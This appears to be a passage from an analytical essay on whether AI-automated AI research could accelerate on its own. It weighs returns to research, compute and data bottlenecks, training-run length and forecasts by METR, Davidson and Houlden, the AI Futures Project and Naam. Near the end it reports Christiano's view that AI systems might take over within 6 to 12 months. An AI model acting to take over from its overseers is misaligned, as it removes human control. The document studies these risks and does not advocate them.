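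Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent, so the next doubling takes longer.

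Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. The engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points are not an exact match. All this suggests the loop was even weaker than the 9 per cent implies.

But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent points were probably worth more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

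The threshold itself depends on r. If research effort has tripled every year, faster algorithmic progress means higher returns and a lower threshold:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6×, the estimate by Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, even the average of 9 per cent would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak relies on one of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress.

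Some algorithms help more at large scales, which may also matter. When compute is fixed, such an algorithm may add fewer points than its effect in growing training runs suggests, and the threshold would then be higher than 15 per cent. But researchers may have favoured these algorithms because compute was growing, and a company that expected its chips to stay fixed might look for different ones.

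### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

Naam puts a lot of weight on how far AI systems are from doing research alone. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that a recent OpenAI model should also succeed 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks that take a person about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but a 16-fold gap suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate what the models can do unaided in research. He also points to a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than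 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

A model that cannot finish research tasks alone can still make people faster, so these results do not directly measure the strength of the loop. But they are a reason to doubt that the engineers' fourfold gain applies to research as a whole. A smaller gain across research as a whole could alone explain most of the difference between the two estimates. With Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain instead of a fourfold one, each ECI point adds just under 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop has to be between five and six times as strong to sustain itself.

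Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating AI's contribution from company budgets. If a company divides its research money sensibly, an input's share of spending shows roughly how much more research effort the company would get from increasing that input. They cite evidence that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI systems, one more point therefore raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. The loop would then have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, the same range as Naam's.

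On these figures, the loop would reach the threshold only when AI systems accounted for between half and all of research spending. But the evidence behind the 15 to 30 per cent is old and combines results from different tasks and models. Recent agents may gain much more from extra capability.

### What newer evidence from the companies changes

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled appeared after these calibrations. It does not show that the loop now sustains itself, because Anthropic's inputs were growing too. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports an objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. The only cause METR ruled out was faster growth in training compute. The threshold requires all compute to stay fixed, including the chips used for experiments and for running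 AI researchers.

The finding could still change the estimate of r. Suppose Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year while its training compute quadrupled. Effective compute would have doubled about 3.6 times a year, with two doublings coming from training compute and 1.6 from algorithms. If benchmark scores now rise 1.9 times as fast and training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to provide 4.8 doublings a year, about three times as many as before. That is a 28-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

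If efficiency rose tenfold during the year in which its growth rate tripled, the Jones model with a λ of 1 implies that research effort rose 30-fold if r was 1, or about 6.5-fold if r was 3. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, combined with a larger staff, could perhaps account for a 30-fold rise if those reports can be trusted. If effort rose much less, returns to research were probably higher than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold would be below 15 per cent.

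Alternatively, benchmark scores may exaggerate the improvement because they cover only well-specified tasks. A 28-fold yearly gain is reason for suspicion because it is well above most estimates for the frontier. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion. If it is right, diminishing returns are not yet severe, but this wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, since adding chips and staff could also keep progress going for a year.

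The staff reports are also evidence of how much each ECI point adds. If the doubling in reported productivity since Claude Mythos 5 reflected a real doubling of research effort, the gain per point would reach the 15 per cent threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher. But people can feel twice as productive without research effort doubling, especially if their experiments still have to wait for chips.

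Data on spending would be more informative than such reports. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again. It could now be anywhere from a few per cent to most of OpenAI's research compute. A small share would support Naam's view that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself, while a share above half would mean that the loop might already be close to doing so.

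## Whether a shortage of computing power would hold the loop back

Even if a company spent most of its research budget on AI researchers, those researchers would need chips to test their ideas. They can rarely predict whether a change to a model or its training data will help, so they usually train one model with the change and one without, and compare the results. Experiments took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

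Automation could make thinking far more plentiful than experiments. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A company with a fixed number of chips could not run a large experiment for each copy, and chips running copies are unavailable for experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges leaving this bottleneck out of a recent model of the loop, which covers only whether AI can replace human thinking.

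### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and E is experiment compute, each measured relative to its present amount, so both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is higher the more easily a company can replace one input with the other. When σ is 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula becomes √(L × E) when σ is 1.

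Suppose AI makes labour unlimited while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 1 / (½/L + ½/E). As L grows, ½/L shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches 1/½, or 2. Even infinitely many researchers could then only double the old pace. This is Amdahl's law for a job in which only half the work can be sped up. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the ceiling is (½)^(−4), or 16 times the old pace.

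| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

The ceilings are lower if experiments matter more than thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the ceilings fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5. The table is also calculated with λ = 1 in the Jones model, which means that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort. If λ were 0.5, 16 times the effort would give only four times the pace.

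Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a fully automated company with fixed chips would keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3. Of the values calculated earlier from growth rates, only the highest, 3.3, meets that condition.

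If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and as effort approaches it, the company can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then even a fixed group of human researchers would accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The ceiling may still be high enough for the loop to speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute stops it. At a σ of 0.9, for example, the ceiling is 512 times the starting effort.

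### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have used much more compute per employee.

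This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not put an upper limit on software progress.

But the leading models also grew so much that an experiment that was large in 2016 would be tiny today. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The new estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

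The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. A single operation became cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the largest models needed so many more operations that its cost rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were probably using it in place of labour if its price was falling, but probably could not do without it if its price was rising.

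Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90 per cent estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed.

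The assumption also has a strange consequence in the second version, where it keeps the number of large experiments constant. If σ were zero, research effort would not have grown at all in ten years, however many people the companies hired. Yet algorithmic efficiency seems to have kept rising by a similar percentage each year, which in the Jones model requires growing effort if ideas are getting harder to find. Perhaps companies ran more large experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed, or did not need more. Or perhaps much of the measured progress came from running a few existing inventions on more chips, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

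The first version also has a problem, because if only the amount of compute mattered, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling, although a distant one at about 325 times the starting effort. The second version gave values between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

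Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than varying the number of people.

### What past discoveries needed

Another way to judge the need for compute is to look at how much earlier inventors used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in the main training stage of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

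Many of the 36 innovations needed little computing power. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Such work can still require many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over a large cluster, took few operations to test but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

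Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if no project could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. Under such limits, researchers would have used compute more carefully, so the true share might be higher.

However, among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the compute used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, or roughly a month on 1,000 H100s. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run 100 such projects at a time, far too few for hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

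But the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so these experiments have become smaller relative to the leading models. This is evidence against the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which experiments have to grow as fast as the largest AI models.

Barnett's figures cover only published methods, and they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. A company could perhaps invent a method with little computing power and then use far more to find out whether it was worth using.

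The most valuable methods may also need the most compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that depend on large amounts of compute. The first group, which includes FlashAttention, gave compute-equivalent gains of up to 3.5x in small experiments, but the innovations with the greatest impact were in the second group.

### Getting more out of the same chips

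Eth and Davidson of Forethought think automated researchers might find ways to work around a shortage of compute. One way is to develop better algorithms, which reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company learned to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could experiment on such models. In the CES formula, doubling efficiency would then double the effective supply of both labour and experiments. The ceiling would rise with efficiency, and the loop would again depend only on whether r exceeds 1.

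This works if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms do not let them run more tests, because each test still takes the same number of operations. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed to test some methods that help only at large scale. Training a model to reason, for example, seems to work only once the model has a certain ability, and better algorithms can bring that ability to smaller models. But testing a method for keeping very large training runs stable would take as much computing power as before.

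Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That was a prediction of how a known method would behave at a larger size, but researchers often need to know which of several new methods will do best. Small experiments can only partly answer that question. Gundlach and colleagues found in small experiments that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs, but they could not determine precisely how large the benefit would be at large scale.

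To sustain the loop, AI researchers would also have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. If they could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the company could run ten times as many, and the ceiling would rise tenfold. The ceiling would then stay at that level, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's model whenever skill at extrapolating is fixed.

A company with plentiful AI labour could also choose its experiments more carefully. AI researchers could look for bugs before each run, spend longer deciding which ideas to test, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. If researchers now learn nothing from four in five experiments, replacing all of those with useful ones would give at most five times as many useful results. This gain would be hardest to achieve for methods that help only at scale, because a method that would win in a long run can look worse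 early on, and researchers may stop the run too soon.

Eth and Davidson also suggest shifting to research that needs less compute, such as work on prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning (short additional training that adapts an existing model). The fact that some gains appear only at scale is less of a problem for this research. However, Barnett notes that companies are using more and more compute for reinforcement learning after the main training stage, so research on this later stage may come to need more compute too. More radically, AI researchers might abandon machine learning and design AI systems directly, without training, though nobody has shown that this would work.

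Eth and Davidson concede that diminishing returns could be steeper on fixed chips. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try previously impractical algorithms, and they may have made the easiest discoveries at each new scale. To account for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The lower range leaves open whether the loop would sustain itself.

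Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful on this point, because researchers with fixed chips might look for different algorithms. Those researchers could develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

### The length of a training run

Even with enough chips for every experiment, a company has to wait for each new model to finish training. For the largest models, the main stage of training can take a data centre several months. If each run took 100 days, the company would get fewer than four new generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked.

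Better algorithms could shorten training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose runs take two months achieves a 30-fold gain in efficiency. It could cut the next run to a third of that length, about 20 days, and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model. If a first run took 100 days and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, any number of generations would fit into 500 days. In practice, testing and installing each model also take time, so the time between generations would not shrink to zero.

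The company gives up some capability with each shorter run, because it could have used the full 30-fold gain on the new model. But shorter runs use fewer operations, so experiments close to the size of the largest models would also need less computing power.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay a software explosion but not prevent it. In its simulations, retraining made the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. The explosion took more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second, except with very extreme parameters. Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods. The simulations assume that progress would accelerate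 if retraining took no time, so they don't test whether r is above 1.

Companies can improve a model between full training runs, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better scaffolding. The delay will matter less if such improvements can account for much of the progress.

### Data and reliable feedback

AI systems also need data to learn from, and chips alone cannot supply all of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the loop does not depend on ever larger amounts of data, because better algorithms can learn more from the same amount. The loop still needs better data. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and they build practice environments where a model must reproduce software that people wrote. Once AI systems surpass people, they will have to produce better data than any human source can. Forethought expects this to slow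 the loop but not stop it.

Such data is easiest to produce when software can check the answer. An AI system can write a large number of mathematics problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass a check. Similar feedback is available for kernels, but it is much harder to get for research judgement. To learn which ideas will work in very large models, an AI system needs examples of ideas that people or other AI systems tried at that scale. Each example requires a large training run, so the shortage of compute contributes to the shortage of data.

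Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the delays could be much longer than Forethought expects. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, he points out that AI research involves many skills that people learn from experience and rarely write down, such as designing experiments and running huge computer clusters. A company could record its experts at work, but Reed expects that it would need months of recordings and that its first attempt to train AI on them would fail. He thinks such setbacks could add several years.

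Davidson replies that learning from little data is clearly possible, because people do it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. He expects automated researchers to find similarly efficient learning methods fairly quickly. He also expects spending on data to solve much of the remaining problem. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

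The human example shows that such methods can exist, but not how long they would take to find. There is also some evidence that money cannot remove every delay. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for leading AI companies. He told Transformer that training models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and that his company can hire only so many of them. He also said that, for now, building environments too quickly produces "slop".

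### Better chips and more factories

AI could help increase the supply of chips, which would allow more research. *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two loops besides the one in software. In the first, AI systems take over research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the second, AI systems and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. The paper predicts that AI will automate the software loop, which has the shortest delays, first and chip production, which has the longest, last.

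A company can use a better algorithm on the chips it already has, but a better chip design requires new chips. Engineers have to complete and check the design, and a factory has to make the chips. AI systems could shorten the design work, but manufacturing and testing would still take time. Some improvements also require new production equipment.

Returns to hardware research have been high. Forethought reports that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for GPUs between 2006 and 2022, though these figures may be somewhat too high. A new chip design could also spread quickly while supply is growing. If the supply of compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If factories produced chips at a constant rate, a new design would take much longer to replace the old stock.

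Making many more chips requires more factories, which take years to build. Robots might eventually build the factories faster, but somebody would first have to make the robots and supply the materials, machines and electricity.

Companies can start expanding before they have robots, because revenue from AI can pay for more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of an office employee. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would give investors a strong reason to buy more. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the one in software.

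Companies already buy chips in response to demand, so the mechanism is plausible. But when factories are full, extra money mainly raises chip prices until someone builds more factories. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI companies have funded most of their spending with money from investors rather than revenue, so growth depends on investors' expectations. Continued expansion could eventually require more money than the economy can provide.

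More chips would not necessarily make the loop accelerate either. If labour were plentiful and σ below 1, research effort would grow about as fast as experiment compute. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, so would effort, roughly, which is close to the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. Automation would then quickly raise the pace of progress, but the pace would gradually fall back to roughly its earlier rate unless chip supply began to grow faster.

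Political opposition could also slow the expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

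## How fast the loop could outrun human invention

Shortages of chips, data and time would slow the loop by uncertain amounts, and forecasts of its speed differ enormously. The forecasts are easier to compare as research speed-ups. A company has a research speed-up of 5 if it makes as much algorithmic progress in one year as human researchers alone would make in five.

The gain in efficiency rises much faster than the speed-up, because yearly gains multiply. If people alone triple algorithmic efficiency every year, two years of progress multiply it by 9, and ten years multiply it by 3^10, or about 59,000.

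| Research speed-up | Gain in efficiency after one year | Time to a millionfold gain | Time to a 10^16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (people alone) | 3× | 12.6 years | 34 years |
| 2 | 9× | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| 5 | 243× | 2.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 59,000× | 15 months | 3.4 years |
| 30 | 200 trillion× | 5 months | 13 months |

(The threefold rate comes from years in which companies kept adding chips. People with a fixed stock might manage less, and every gain in the table would then be smaller.)

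A company could plausibly sustain a twofold speed-up for several years, but a tenfold speed-up is much harder to sustain. One year of it would bring a larger gain than the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and co-workers estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to transformers brought a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023, so the company would need almost two inventions of that size every year.

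A speed-up of 10 gives absurd numbers if it lasts three years. Suppose a model that can do all of a company's research takes 10^28 operations to train. After those three years, training an equally good model would take about 5 × 10^13 operations, which one H100 could do in a twentieth of a second. The company would probably use most of the gain to make its models more capable rather than to train them with less computation, but nobody knows how far either could go. A high speed-up could last only if researchers kept finding new kinds of method, because refining today's methods has limits. Fitting code better to the chip stops helping once the code runs at the chip's peak rate, and filtering the same web pages again can help only so much.

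### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates how far a fast loop would get. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. It assumes that the company's compute then stays constant, that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks, and that each doubling of effective compute improves the models as much as it has in recent years.

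They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Largest possible further gain in efficiency | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| Times the pace doubles when labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed number of chips for experiments. In one of Davidson and Houlden's estimates, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is about 15. Estimates based on surveys and interviews with AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because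 earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

For r, they started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times. Allowing for more capable models and for gains made after the main training raised it to about 4. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips and for returns that worsen over time lowered it to 1.2. The adjustments are partly guesswork, and they change r by more than its distance from 1, above which progress accelerates and below which it slows.

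The limit on efficiency is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore be a gain of about 10,000-fold, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a millionfold. They guess that AI could go on to learn 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficiently as people do. They estimate roughly that a person takes in only about a billion pieces of information in 30 years, which is very few for a brain with some 10^14 connections, and most of it is irrelevant to AI research. But they found no precedent for such large gains. The biggest they cite is a roughly 100-fold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

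In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. In the middle case, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, when algorithms are about 70 times as efficient as at the start. Progress is still very fast then, but it starts to slow.

The results are for a company that has already automated its research, so they don't include the chance that this never happens.

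| Amount of progress, at the recent overall rate | Chance of making it within one year | Chance of making it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years took AI from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three took it to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

These are years of overall progress, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume each has supplied half, so a company with fixed chips needs six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress. If software improves threefold a year, six years of it gives a 729-fold gain, close to the 1,000-fold increase in effective compute that they use for three years of overall progress. Ten years of overall progress would need a 10^10-fold gain, which exceeds some of their assumed limits. Thirty years would need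 a 10^30-fold gain, which they rule out unless somebody finds a radically different way to make AI.

The one-year results follow almost entirely from the assumed initial speed-up. At a constant pace, six years of software progress in one year would require a speed-up of 6, and about 60 per cent of the sampled values are higher than that. Twenty years of progress would require a speed-up of 20, and 17 per cent of the values are higher. Over a year, then, the cases that accelerate and the cases that slow down roughly cancel out.

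The loop's acceleration affects the four-month figures more than the one-year figures. At a constant pace, only about 21 per cent of cases would make three years of overall progress in four months, half the share in the simulation, and none would make ten years' worth. The one-year figures depend mainly on whether 900 times the labour would speed up software progress about eightfold.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, mainly because they assumed higher returns and more room for improvement. They think the broad conclusions are meaningful but have little faith in the exact numbers.

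Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied the compute behind past innovations) expect much less. Davidson and Houlden report that the two doubt a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. People who triple efficiency every year take about 2.1 years to make that gain. AI researchers progressing ten times as fast would take two and a half months. If the pace then returned to normal, the company would finish the year with about 2.9 years of software progress, less than half of the six years in the simulation's 60 per cent case. A shortage of compute for experiments could end the acceleration that early if thinking cannot easily replace experiments.

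### METR's search for bottlenecks

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this assessment. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, according to The Indian Express.

The finding does not establish that progress will accelerate, because progress can continue without accelerating. For example, a shortage of experiment compute could hold the research speed-up at a factor of 2 while Anthropic's models still improved every month. However, METR considers the lack of observed bottlenecks a reason to take faster acceleration seriously, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that there is a "significant risk" of it.

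The acceleration may have started to matter before METR finished its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Many people took the November report as a sign of a faster takeoff, meaning a quicker rise from AI that helps researchers to AI that far exceeds them. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said on a podcast that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano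 called for a pause until safety and security had greatly improved.

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

### The AI Futures Project's update

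The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two kinds of system. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is good enough that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can do all white-collar work.

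All the forecasters now think the first kind will probably arrive in 2027. They give the second a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The two dates are so close that the forecasters must expect a very fast loop once AI can do all the research.

Their forecasts had been much later. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave the superhuman researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's August post, reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an earlier milestone, a system that could replace all of a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

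METR's report was the biggest reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. They consider the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They estimated the arrival date in several ways:

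| What they extended into the future | When the superhuman researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| The recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement of which ideas to try | July or September 2027 |
| The gain in research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
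| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they all rely on recent evidence from AI companies, much of it from Anthropic, and several use the same METR estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller increase, it would have sped up progress about 1.2-fold, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. The full model also gives a later date if the speed-up from AI was already 1.2-fold in May, because the growth since then would be less sudden.

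The 1.7 figure describes overall progress, so it has to be converted before comparing it with the table of yearly gains. If chips and algorithms normally contribute equally and the contribution from chips keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Algorithms would then improve 14-fold a year instead of threefold, which is high enough to suggest again that benchmark scores overstate the acceleration.

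Another possibility is that METR credits AI with work that chips did. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, software progress becomes 2^0.55 (about 1.46) times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to add research compute as its researchers became more productive, because each of them could then use more experiments. On that assumption, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration rather than 80 per cent.

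If overall progress doubled and AI caused at most half of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of at most 1.33. Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders would need the company's figures for research compute to confirm it. But if it is right, Lifland and colleagues started their forecasts from too high a speed-up, at least for a company that cannot add chips.

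### Why others expect a slower loop

Naam compares the same scenario with measured results and reaches the opposite conclusion. *AI 2027* predicted that in July 2026 AI systems would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the models reached that success rate only for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, a 44-fold difference. Naam's newer post from November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds data from Google and reports that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted.

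AI progress can therefore be five months ahead of the scenario by one measure and far behind it by another. Lifland and colleagues compare how much AI speeds up a company that people still direct, while Naam compares how long AI can work without people. The two analyses also cover different companies, since Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. An assistant that needs help every 15 minutes might still double the speed of research. But people would then limit the pace, so the simulation's very high speed-ups would be out of reach until the models could work alone for much longer.

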